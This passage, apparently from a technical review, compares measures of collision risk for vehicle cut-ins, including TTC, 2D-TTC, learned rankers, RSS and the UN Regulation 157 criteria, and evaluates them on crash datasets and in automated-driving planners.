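One-dimensional TTC becomes less informative in the last half second before impact, probably because of the failure described earlier for cars side by side. 2D-TTC is almost perfectly informative by then, but three seconds before impact it was little better than guessing. It gave a crash a higher risk than a harmless conflict only 62 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 69 percent for evasive acceleration.

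Evasive acceleration performed best in every comparison in the study. Adding it to 2D-TTC removed a further 24 percent of the uncertainty, while adding 2D-TTC to evasive acceleration removed less than 1 percent. However, the researchers who developed evasive acceleration also ran the test. Investigators reconstructed the crashes, while most of the harmless conflicts came from recordings of passing traffic, so some of the measured difference between the two groups may come from how the vehicle paths were produced. This would affect all the measures to some extent.

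It is also slower to compute. A calculation takes 5 milliseconds on average, compared with about 7 microseconds per pair of vehicles for Jiao's 2D-TTC program. If the 5 milliseconds covers one pair, a car that checked 20 neighbours one after another would need 100 milliseconds, the whole interval between records when there are ten per second. Processing several pairs at once would solve that, so the slower speed is not a reason to reject the measure.

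### Training a score to rank moments by danger

Unlike GSSM, the ranking model of Li and colleagues is trained on crashes and near-crashes. Its data were the 180 reconstructed 100-Car events and 129 safe sequences from the same recordings, at least three seconds away from any event. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs of moments ranked by danger, as described earlier, and held out some events for testing in each training run. They then trained it on all the 100-Car data and applied it to SHRP2 crashes, which were not in its training data.

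Their main score is the average share of safe sequences that pass without an alarm when thresholds are loose enough to catch between 90 and 100 percent of the dangerous events. A score of 80 means that catching nearly every event also raises false alarms in about a fifth of the safe sequences. Random guessing would score 5. They also report the best precision among thresholds that catch at least 90 percent of events, and the longest average lead time among thresholds with at least 90 percent precision.

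| Measure | 100-Car: score | 100-Car: precision at 90% recall | 100-Car: lead time | SHRP2: score | SHRP2: precision at 90% recall | SHRP2: lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-TTC | 80.1 | 65% | 3.29 s | 52.0 | 0% | 1.83 s |
| Time Advantage | 84.0 | 98% | 2.94 s | 44.2 | 76% | 0.75 s |
| Emergency Index | 83.9 | 97% | 3.45 s | 45.0 | 70% | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 82.8 | 97% | 3.49 s | 76.5 | 94% | 2.63 s |
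| Ranking model | 97.1 | 99% | 4.32 s | 85.9 | 94% | 5.96 s |

2D-TTC's precision of zero at 90 percent recall on the SHRP2 crashes almost certainly means that no threshold caught 90 percent of the crashes. It can't mean that all the alarms were false, because 2D-TTC's lead time of 1.83 seconds comes from a threshold at which at least 90 percent of its alarms were right. An alarm based on 2D-TTC can sound only if the value is finite at some point, so if it stays infinite throughout more than a tenth of the crash recordings, no threshold can reach 90 percent recall. Precision at 80 percent recall is also zero, so 2D-TTC probably stayed infinite throughout more than a fifth of the recordings.

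The 100-Car results already suggest the same limit. When 2D-TTC had to catch 80 percent of the events, its precision was 99 percent, but at 90 percent its precision dropped to 65 percent. Sounding the alarm in every sequence would give 58 percent, since 180 of the 309 sequences are dangerous. 2D-TTC therefore seems to recognise most events with almost no false alarms but provide no useful signal for the rest.

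2D-TTC may be infinite throughout a real crash because of errors in the reconstruction. If the radar data put the other vehicle a metre too far to one side, a collision can look like a near pass, and the extrapolated paths then never touch. The formula may also be the cause. Li and colleagues cite the version by Guo and colleagues, which assumes that both vehicles point the same way and so suits neither turning nor crossing traffic. In the carefully reconstructed crashes of Cheng and colleagues, 2D-TTC removed 97 percent of the uncertainty a tenth of a second before impact. This suggests that the SHRP2 failures are due more to the data or the choice of formula than to extrapolating in two dimensions.

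The score of 52.0 is suspect for the same reason. 2D-TTC gets the same score for recall above 80 percent as for recall above 90, which would be unlikely if the scores came from real thresholds. More likely, the program filled in a part of the curve that 2D-TTC never reached. The score also puts 2D-TTC ahead of Time Advantage and the Emergency Index, even though both of them did reach 90 percent recall. The fall from 80 to 52 is therefore a sign that 2D-TTC missed many crashes, but the size of the fall means little.

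The ranking model's lead times also need careful interpretation. In the 100-Car data, a dangerous sequence begins when the annotated event begins or 4.5 seconds before impact, whichever is earlier, so an average lead time of 4.32 seconds means that the alarm often sounded close to the start of the sequence. The training encourages such early alarms, because one type of comparison trains the network to rank any moment from a dangerous event as riskier than any moment from a safe sequence. The safe sequences also exclude braking harder than 1.5 m/s². The network could therefore partly be learning to distinguish tense traffic from calm traffic, which is useful but is not the same as predicting a particular crash 6 seconds ahead. A smooth lane change lasts about 6 seconds, so the other driver has usually not begun to move over that early.

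Cheng and colleagues' results give some support to this reading. The harmless encounters in their test were also conflicts, and even the best measure could barely distinguish them from crashes at 3 seconds. Distinguishing crashes from calm driving is much easier. Nobody has tested the ranking model against harmless conflicts, so nobody knows how much of its advantage would remain.

The most useful result for a designer may be the gain from combining existing measures. Li and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of GSSM and the Emergency Index, with only six adjustable parameters. On the 100-Car events it scored 96.1, against 82.8 for GSSM alone and 83.9 for the Emergency Index alone, and it made no false alarms at 90 percent recall. The learned weights were almost equal. A gain this large implies that the two measures fail on different events, so a measure of unusual closeness and a measure of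 the coming collision complement each other. Retraining GSSM on comparisons raised its score only to 83.2.

They also tried training on simulated conflicts. A model trained only on these scored about 20 on real events. Adding simulated conflicts raised the score from 71 to 84 when there were few real ones, and made hardly any difference when there were many. These results are a reason to be cautious about the simulated cut-ins discussed earlier, where every vehicle followed a simple rule.

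### From test precision to precision on the road

Precision depends on the ratio of dangerous to safe sequences in a test. The 100-Car test has more dangerous sequences than safe ones, but on the road dangerous ones are rare. The 100-Car study recorded 828 crashes and near-crashes in 2 million miles, about one every 2,400 miles, or 60 hours of driving at 40 miles an hour.

A measure with 97 percent precision at 90 percent recall detects 162 of the 180 events and raises about 5 false alarms in the 129 safe sequences, a rate of 4 percent. If each safe sequence represented ten seconds of ordinary driving, the measure would raise a false alarm about every four minutes, or more than 800 for each real event. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since the safe sequences are short and unusually calm. But a warning system could have a precision in the high nineties in these tests and still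 raise so many false alarms that drivers would switch it off within a day. Cheng and colleagues' alert intervals are a better guide because they come from long recordings of everyday traffic.

### A fuzzy-logic measure tried on cut-ins

Xu and colleagues ran one of the few tests that include cut-ins by design. Their measure starts from inverse TTC, which is 1 divided by TTC, so the value goes to 0 rather than infinity when two vehicles stop closing. They combine inverse TTC with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A neighbouring car drifting towards the lane line can then count as a partial threat, instead of being classified as either in the lane or out of it.

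The researchers extracted hard braking, sudden lane changes, cut-ins and pre-crash situations from NGSIM, a set of trajectories taken from video of American roads. They report that their measure identified these more accurately than traditional measures did. In a separate comparison on other driving from the same recordings, their measure had a 0.923 chance of ranking a risky situation above a safe one, compared with 0.907 for the probabilistic risk field, which assumes normally distributed accelerations, and 0.891 for ACT.

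The differences are small, and all three measures account for sideways motion. The reference used to score them is also weaker than in the other tests. Apart from the pre-crash cases, the events are manoeuvres such as cut-ins and hard braking in NGSIM, most of which end harmlessly. The result shows that the measure recognises situations that researchers consider risky, but not that it recognises the ones that lead to crashes.

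### What the recordings miss about cut-ins

The reconstructed events are least complete for the most dangerous cut-ins, which start with the other car alongside. A forward radar does not detect a car in that position, so the SHRP2 recordings contain no track of it until it has pulled ahead into the radar's view. In the earlier example of two cars side by side at the same speed, 2D-TTC gives a lead time of 1.7 seconds, but a replay from the forward radar would not contain the second car. Researchers can either drop such an event from the test or count it as a miss for every measure, but neither choice shows which measure would have worked with better sensors.

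Even when a car starts ahead and to one side, the radar begins recording it late. No measure can warn before the radar starts tracking the car, so the measures that would have reacted earliest lose the most warning time. These tests therefore probably understate the advantage of two-dimensional measures over same-lane TTC in close cut-ins, and they can't show by how much.

Cut-ins made by the instrumented car are also missing, because the driver at risk is behind it, outside a forward radar's view. The 100-Car recordings include events with following vehicles, but only 13 of the 180 involve an adjacent lane.

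The definition of a near-crash also excludes very close cut-ins to which nobody reacted, because it requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre. Such a cut-in could end up among the safe sequences, where a correct alarm would be counted as false.

### Forecasts against extrapolation

GSSM and the ranking model both learn from data and beat extrapolated measures on recorded crashes. Neither forecasts where a vehicle will go, so their success is not evidence for measures built on forecast trajectories. These tests include no trajectory forecaster as a baseline. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out learned prediction to isolate the timing of the measures themselves.

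*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It describes a warning system based on a neural network that models how traffic develops in space and time. The system's average lead time was 2.8 seconds, against 2.1 for an enhanced version of TTC. It averaged 3.2 seconds above 80 km/h, where braking distances are longer, and 2.3 seconds below 40 km/h. In 95 percent of dangerous situations, it gave at least 1.8 seconds of warning.

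An extra 0.7 seconds of warning would be useful, since a car at 30 m/s covers 21 m in that time. But a longer lead time alone doesn't show that a forecast is better, because a looser threshold also lengthens it. Forward-collision systems also deal mainly with the vehicle ahead, so a comparison on cut-ins, with false alarms held equal as in the 658-crash test, would be much more persuasive.

Wu and colleagues compared TTC from a learned forecast with traditional TTC in individual cases. In one, the forecast gave an inverse TTC mostly between 0.25 and 0.55 per second, or a TTC of 1.8 to 4 seconds. Traditional TTC gave a single value with no measure of uncertainty. A designer may well prefer the range, but one example can't show whether actual outcomes fall within such ranges as often as predicted.

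*NsBM-GAT* (2025) trains a crash-risk model on trajectories from before real crashes, which few earlier models had used. The model combines a neural network for interacting vehicles with an extreme value distribution. The study compares it with a simplified version of the same model, TTC, TTC with acceleration included, and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. These comparisons can show whether learning from crashes works better than simple formulas, but this study, too, includes neither 2D-TTC nor a separate trajectory forecaster.

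The available recordings make the missing test difficult to run. A forecaster's advantage in a cut-in comes from using the lanes and the surrounding traffic. The inputs that Li and colleagues computed from the crash data describe the two vehicles' sizes, speeds, headings and spacing, but not lane markings or any third vehicle. A forecaster given only those inputs would have little information beyond what 2D-TTC already uses. Drone recordings include lanes and surrounding traffic, but they show ordinary driving and contain hardly any crashes. A fair test needs crashes recorded together with their surroundings, such as those that an automated car's cameras and laser scanners would capture on every side.

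## Cut-in risk in automated driving: rules, planners and road data

A warning system leaves the final judgement to the driver, but in an automated car the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, acts directly on the risk value. No human is there to back it up if it misses a cut-in, and a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily with traffic behind it. The planner therefore needs a value that rises early in a cut-in, stays low for the many neighbouring vehicles the car passes without incident, and can be computed many times a second from the car's own sensors. Regulators have to decide which cut-ins a car must handle safely before they approve it, and they can do so knowing exactly how each test cut-in unfolded.

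### The cut-in criterion in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating oncoming traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

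Under that text, the system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in and holds its speed, provided that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and that

$$
TTC_{LaneIntrusion} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35
$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed in m/s and the result is in seconds. The TTC is the value when the intruding car's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m inside the ego lane. The right-hand side matches a simple braking calculation, in which a car that keeps its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² uses up $0.35\,v_{rel} + v_{rel}^2/12$ metres of the gap. Dividing that distance by $v_{rel}$ gives the formula.

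In the running example, where a car 20 m ahead drifts in at 1 m/s while the ego vehicle closes at 5 m/s, the car's tyre crosses that line after about 1.15 seconds. TTC is then 2.85 seconds, above the 0.77-second threshold, so the system must avoid a crash. The rule would allow a crash only if the gap at that moment were under 3.8 m.

With the other car at 20 m/s instead of 25, the closing speed is 10 m/s. TTC at lane intrusion is 0.85 seconds, below the threshold of 1.18 seconds, so this criterion no longer requires the system to avoid the crash. Yet 2D-TTC is 2 seconds when the drift begins, and a car that started braking 0.35 seconds after that would need only 3 m/s² to avoid the crash. The criterion misses this because, like lane-bound TTC, it is measured only once the other car reaches the lane line. A general clause partly closes this gap by requiring the system to avoid any collision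 that it can safely avoid without causing another.

The formula does not cover two of the earlier cases. In the first, a car drifts in from alongside at the same speed as the ego vehicle, and the formula applies only to slower cars. A separate clause just requires the system to adjust its speed or position "as appropriate". In the second, a car cuts in 10 m ahead at equal speed and then brakes. The regulation requires the system to cope with a leader's full braking, but not if the leader's cut-in had already shortened the following distance below the minimum. In that case, the system must restore the distance without harsh braking, unless an emergency develops.

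The regulation is much stricter when the automated car is changing lanes. The car must not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3 m/s², assuming that braking starts 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins if the approaching car was in full view for a second beforehand. The gap must also never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. For an automated car at 25 m/s and an approaching car at 30 m/s, the required gap is about 31 m. The human driver in the running example crosses the line with a gap of only 16 m, so an automated car could not legally have made that cut-in.

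GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a later supplement to the 2023 version, so a designer should work from the current text.

### The two model drivers

An annex to the regulation provides two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. Engineers run a model through a simulated cut-in, and if the modelled driver crashes, they may class that cut-in as unpreventable.

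One model with fixed thresholds detects a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It allows 0.4 seconds for risk assessment and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes, at about 7.6 m/s², only if TTC along the road is under 2 seconds.

The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, starts with a sideways check. With $d_{lat}$ as the sideways gap, $u$ as the other car's sideways speed, $d_{lon}$ as the gap along the road, $\Delta v$ as the closing speed and $l_1$ and $l_2$ as the cars' lengths, it looks for

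$$
\frac{d_{lat}}{u} < \frac{d_{lon} + l_1 + l_2}{\Delta v} + 0.1
$$

which means that the other car would reach the ego vehicle's side before the ego vehicle had completely passed it. If so, the model compares the gap with two stopping distances, one for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and one for hard braking at 6 m/s², on the assumption that the other car brakes at 7 m/s². The shorter the gap, the harder the model brakes, up to 4 m/s². It goes beyond that only if the closing speed itself threatens a collision.

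The two models handle the standing example very differently:

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts after | 2.0 s | 0.75 s |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Gap once the speeds match | 7 m | 12 m |

Both models avoid the crash. When the other car drives at 20 m/s, however, the threshold model is still reacting until 1.5 seconds, with less than 5 m left, and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 8 m/s. The Fuzzy Safety Model stops closing the gap with a metre or two left. The cut-in counts as unpreventable under the threshold model but preventable under the Fuzzy Safety Model.

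The fuzzy model's sideways check resembles 2D-TTC, which extrapolates both cars' motion in two dimensions. In the running example, the check reacts to any sideways drift above 0.28 m/s, almost exactly the speed at which 2D-TTC becomes finite. But the check has no upper speed limit, so it also reacts to the driver who moves over at 1.5 m/s, for whom 2D-TTC is infinite.

The drawback is that the model is oversensitive at long range. If the same slower car is 50 m ahead, a drift of 0.14 m/s is enough to pass the sideways check, and the gap is short enough for the model to brake at the full 4 m/s². The model would therefore brake firmly for a car that is only wandering within its lane.

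Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 cut-in near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American naturalistic driving study. The radar tracks had gaps and sometimes mixed up vehicles, so the researchers drew boxes around the other car by hand in the forward video. They then removed the human driver's braking and kept the ego vehicle at constant speed until the model being tested started braking.

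The threshold model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events, and the researchers conclude that it does not represent a careful driver as it should. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than the drivers, and the researchers consider it too careful. They suspect that it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements, which fits the calculation above.

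The three crashes are weaker evidence than they seem, because every event in the sample was a near-crash, so the human drivers avoided all 38 by selection. The full set of 685 events included three real crashes, but none reached the final sample. The timing result is more robust. A near-crash requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, which tends to select drivers who braked late, so a model that brakes even later is hard to call competent. The same selection makes the fuzzy model's early braking less surprising, since a driver who eased off that early would rarely have been in the data. The sample also leaves out distracted drivers, drivers who steered away and cut-ins on sharper curves.

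### The newer regulation on automated driving systems

The "competent and careful" driver will matter more under the next set of rules. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for systems that do all of the driving, which must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes the same standard in the January draft, but with the wording "competent and careful".

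UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but the wait is longer for countries that apply UN type approval. The United Nations (2026) issued the notice for draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It passes unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It covers passenger and goods vehicles of every size, plus light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

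This approach requires a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep reporting on its performance after sale. The cars must also store safety-relevant data. Because the approach doesn't prescribe a single formula, manufacturers have more freedom in choosing a risk measure, but someone still has to decide what a careful driver would have done in a given cut-in, and the two models above give different answers. The reporting duty could eventually help, because it should produce records of real cut-ins from cars that sense in every direction.

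### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS sets one minimum distance between vehicles along the road and another across it, rather than estimating when a crash will happen. A situation counts as dangerous only when the vehicles are closer than the minimum in both directions.

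The distance along the road assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can, while the car behind may accelerate throughout its response time before it brakes:

$$
d_{lon} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)
$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b$ is the minimum braking it applies afterward, and $B$ is the front car's maximum braking.

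The distance across the road follows the same reasoning. Each car may accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time, and then slows its sideways motion to zero:

$$
d_{lat} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_i\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_s\rho^2 + \frac{(u_i + a_s\rho)^2}{2b_s}\right)
$$

where $u_i$ is each car's sideways speed towards the other, $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the sideways acceleration and braking, and $\mu$ is a small allowance for wandering.

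RSS leaves the parameters to the user. With the regulation's response time of 0.75 seconds and its hard-braking rates of 6 and 7 m/s², and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the standing example needs 61 m along the road and has 20. That distance is too short for any car within 61 m in the next lane, so the sideways distance has to separate the dangerous neighbours from the harmless ones. With a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and an allowance of 0.1 m, it does so quite well:

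| Other car, 1.7 m to the side | Required sideways distance |
|---|---|
| Holds its lane | 0.24 m |
| Holds its lane, but the sensor reports a drift of 0.5 m/s | 0.87 m |
| Drifts in at 1 m/s | 1.80 m |

RSS classes the drifting car as dangerous from the start and raises no alarm for ordinary overtaking. It also raises no alarm for the noisy reading in the middle row, which would give a 2D-TTC of 4 seconds. In the smoother lane change described earlier, where the sideways speed builds up gradually, RSS flags the danger about 2.3 seconds before impact, compared with 1 second for lane-bound TTC and 2.8 seconds for 2D-TTC with a 4-second threshold.

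RSS also covers cut-ins with no closing speed. When both cars travel at 30 m/s and the new leader is 10 m ahead, TTC is infinite, but the minimum safe distance under RSS is 41 m. Unlike extrapolated measures, RSS guarantees that no collision occurs if every driver responds as the rules prescribe and nobody exceeds the assumed limits.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the required response depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger arose. In a cut-in this is usually the sideways distance, so the drifting driver must stop drifting, and an ego vehicle that is holding its lane doesn't have to do anything more. Braking follows from a separate rule, that a car should avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If a planner implements only the distance rules, its vehicle could be in a crash that light braking would have prevented and still not be at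 fault under those rules.

RSS also requires long gaps. In the running example, once both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, it requires 33 m, but the cut-in left only 10 m. The automated car has to drop back, and on a busy motorway a gap of that length encourages another cut-in. More cautious assumptions lengthen the gap further. If the automated car is assumed to brake at only 4 m/s², the gap required in the original example rises from 61 m to 102 m.

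### How drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines whether drivers exploit cautious automated cars. The researchers searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's automated cars on highways and main roads, in which the car's sensors track the surrounding traffic ten times a second. A detector with eight conditions found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The researchers took most of their measurements at the instant the car cutting in entered the lane.

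| At lane entry | In front of Waymo car | In front of human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median amount by which it was faster than its new follower | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers cutting in left about 2 m less space in front of the Waymo cars than in front of human drivers, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared only cars moving at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m). The difference is proportionally larger in time. At the median speeds of about 45 km/h for the Waymo cars and 34 km/h for the other followers, the gaps equal roughly 0.6 and 1.0 seconds of headway. However, the shortest gaps were more common in front of human drivers.

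Alhuraish and colleagues define the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of its target, so a positive value means the car in front is pulling away. In 91.4 percent of the 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo car, the new leader was at least as fast as the Waymo, so TTC existed in only 61. The speed figures point towards lower immediate risk, because a short gap that is opening is less dangerous than one that is closing. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger difference as drivers closing on the automated car faster, and take it as a sign of exploitation, which contradicts their own definition.

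There are other reasons to be cautious about the measurements. The median "minimum distance" during the lane change is 12.1 m, larger than the median gap at entry, which is impossible if both are distances between bumpers. The minimum distance may be measured between the cars' centres, since adding a car's length to the gap gives about 12.1 m. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the detector's minimum of 0.5 seconds. At the sideways speeds typical of German motorway cut-ins, a car moves only about half a metre in that time, so some of the events may be fragments of lane changes.

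The cause is also unclear. The researchers acknowledge that Waymo's cars keep longer gaps than human drivers do, which by itself changes who cuts in and where. They recommend that planners add at least 2 m of buffer in such situations, but if long gaps attract cut-ins, the extra buffer could attract more.

The 91.4 percent figure is the most useful one for choosing a measure. Regulation No. 157's cut-in formula covers only slower vehicles, so if it applied to these cars, it would leave out roughly nine in ten of the cut-ins. In one cut-in that the study replays, the other driver was at first faster than the Waymo car, so TTC had no value, but then braked while merging. The gap shrank from 12 m to 5 m, and TTC fell to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo car's braking brought it back above 3 seconds. The paper calls this case representative, although the Waymo car was already closing when the other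 vehicle entered its lane, which happened in fewer than one in ten cut-ins.

### Risk measures inside the planner

Many planners use model predictive control. Several times a second, the software works out the best sequence of steering and braking for the next few seconds, carries out the first step and starts again. A risk measure can enter this calculation as a cost, which the planner weighs against progress and comfort, or as a constraint, which sets a limit on risk. With a cost, the planner can choose a riskier plan if it saves enough time. A constraint excludes any plan over the limit, however much time it would save, and this can leave the planner with no permitted plan.

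The problem with constraints is clearest with lane-bound TTC. Suppose a planner must reject any plan in which TTC falls below 4 seconds. In the running example, the constraint has no effect for 1.75 seconds, until the other car's centre crosses the lane line. TTC is then 2.25 seconds, already below the limit. The ego vehicle would have to slow by 2.2 m/s instantly to comply, so no plan qualifies and the car needs an emergency fallback.

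With 2D-TTC, the same constraint acts at the start of the drift, when the value is exactly 4 seconds. The ego vehicle has to brake at 1.25 m/s² at first, then progressively less, because the closing speed only has to fall in proportion to the gap. The braking is gentle, but the gap shrinks to 1.6 m after ten seconds while the planner still satisfies the constraint. A TTC constraint therefore also needs a minimum distance or headway, which RSS supplies.

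A planner that limits the collision probability computed from forecasts can respond to a cut-in before the sideways motion is clear. As described earlier, though, a limit of 1 percent means little if the forecast probabilities are off by several points.

Salah and colleagues suggest giving the controller several numbers instead of one: how many road users are exposed, how close a collision is, how severe it would be and how long the danger has lasted. An imminent collision requires constraining the car's path during the encounter, whereas persistent danger at a junction is a reason to change the next signal cycle. Observed post-encroachment time (PET) can help measure exposure and persistence but not how close a collision is, because it is known only after the encounter. The weight given to each number is left to the application.

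In *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, Zu, Cai and Li (2026) put a risk index into a simulated planner that decides when an automated car may change lanes and when it should abort. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines headway with the braking needed to match the leader's speed, using nine rules whose parameters the software learns from data. Because headway remains meaningful when there is no closing speed and TTC is infinite, the index covers that case too. Both inputs are measured along the road, however, and the planner checks sideways conflicts separately.

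The index gave 1.84 seconds of warning, compared with 0.86 for a TTC threshold, and reduced the hardest braking needed from 4.92 to 2.34 m/s². Each run took 1.42 milliseconds, within the simulation's 10-millisecond control cycle. In 1,000 simulations with varied speeds, sensor noise, road friction and cut-in timing, the car had no collisions and a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent. That result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would be far too high for road use. The study also doesn't compare warning times at equal false-alarm rates, so part of the extra second may come from a looser threshold.

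### Scoring planners

Developers most often compare planners by collision rate, which doesn't distinguish a car that kept a wide margin from one that avoided a crash by centimetres. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise, the nuPlan benchmark score, which includes minimum TTC but drops to zero after any collision that is the planner's fault.

FutureRisk scores a completed drive from 0 to 1. It first calculates a required safety time by adding a reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and a margin for uncertainty. A neural network can adjust this time by up to a factor of two in either direction. A second part of the network estimates when a critical event, such as a collision or an unusually sharp evasive manoeuvre, would occur. The score combines the two times, with a limited learned correction, and is high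 when the estimated time to the critical event is shorter than the required safety time.

FutureRisk reads what the other vehicles went on to do, so it is a recorded-trajectory measure, and a planner cannot use it while driving. Luo and colleagues tested how well it separates collisions from other drives in DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes and conflicts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

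| Measure | Score on DeepAccident |
|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 |
| TTC extrapolated with the current turn | 0.685 |
| TTC extrapolated without turning | 0.684 |
| PET | 0.667 |
| Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure | 0.567 |
| RSS | 0.529 |

RSS barely beats guessing at ranking crashes, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a fixed envelope that is too conservative. That explanation is fair, since RSS flags nearly every close encounter, but RSS was not designed to rank crashes. It did best of all the measures at ordering collision-free drives by how sharply someone had to brake or swerve, with a correlation of 0.363 against 0.276 for FutureRisk. The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure, which learns normal spacing from real driving, scored low on the simulated crashes but did very well on real crashes and near-crashes. This suggests that simulated crashes differ from real ones in ways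 that affect such a measure.

FutureRisk had the advantage of training on other DeepAccident recordings. Without its training on critical events, it separated collisions slightly better (0.821), but its correlation with evasive severity fell to 0.082, so there is a trade-off between the two goals.

To see how smoothly the scores respond, the researchers took one collision and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. The TTC score dropped from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 cm apart, while FutureRisk changed gradually. But FutureRisk changed by only 0.19 over the full 6 m, so it is smooth partly because it fails to distinguish a crash from a comfortable miss.

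Luo and colleagues also scored four published planners on 13 to 15 simulated accident scenes each. FutureRisk and collision rate agreed on the two safest planners but ranked the other two, UniAD and VAD, in opposite orders. UniAD had the lower average FutureRisk score, 0.382 against 0.423, but VAD had the lower collision rate. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap in scores almost entirely to one scene, in which UniAD crashed and scored 0.962, while VAD came within 3.4 m of another vehicle without hitting it and scored 0.975. Without that scene, VAD's average falls to 0.383, but they did not remove the scene from UniAD's average. Doing so would lower it to about 0.34, so the gap would remain. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so the test could not include drivers who brake in response to the planner or cut in because it left a gap.
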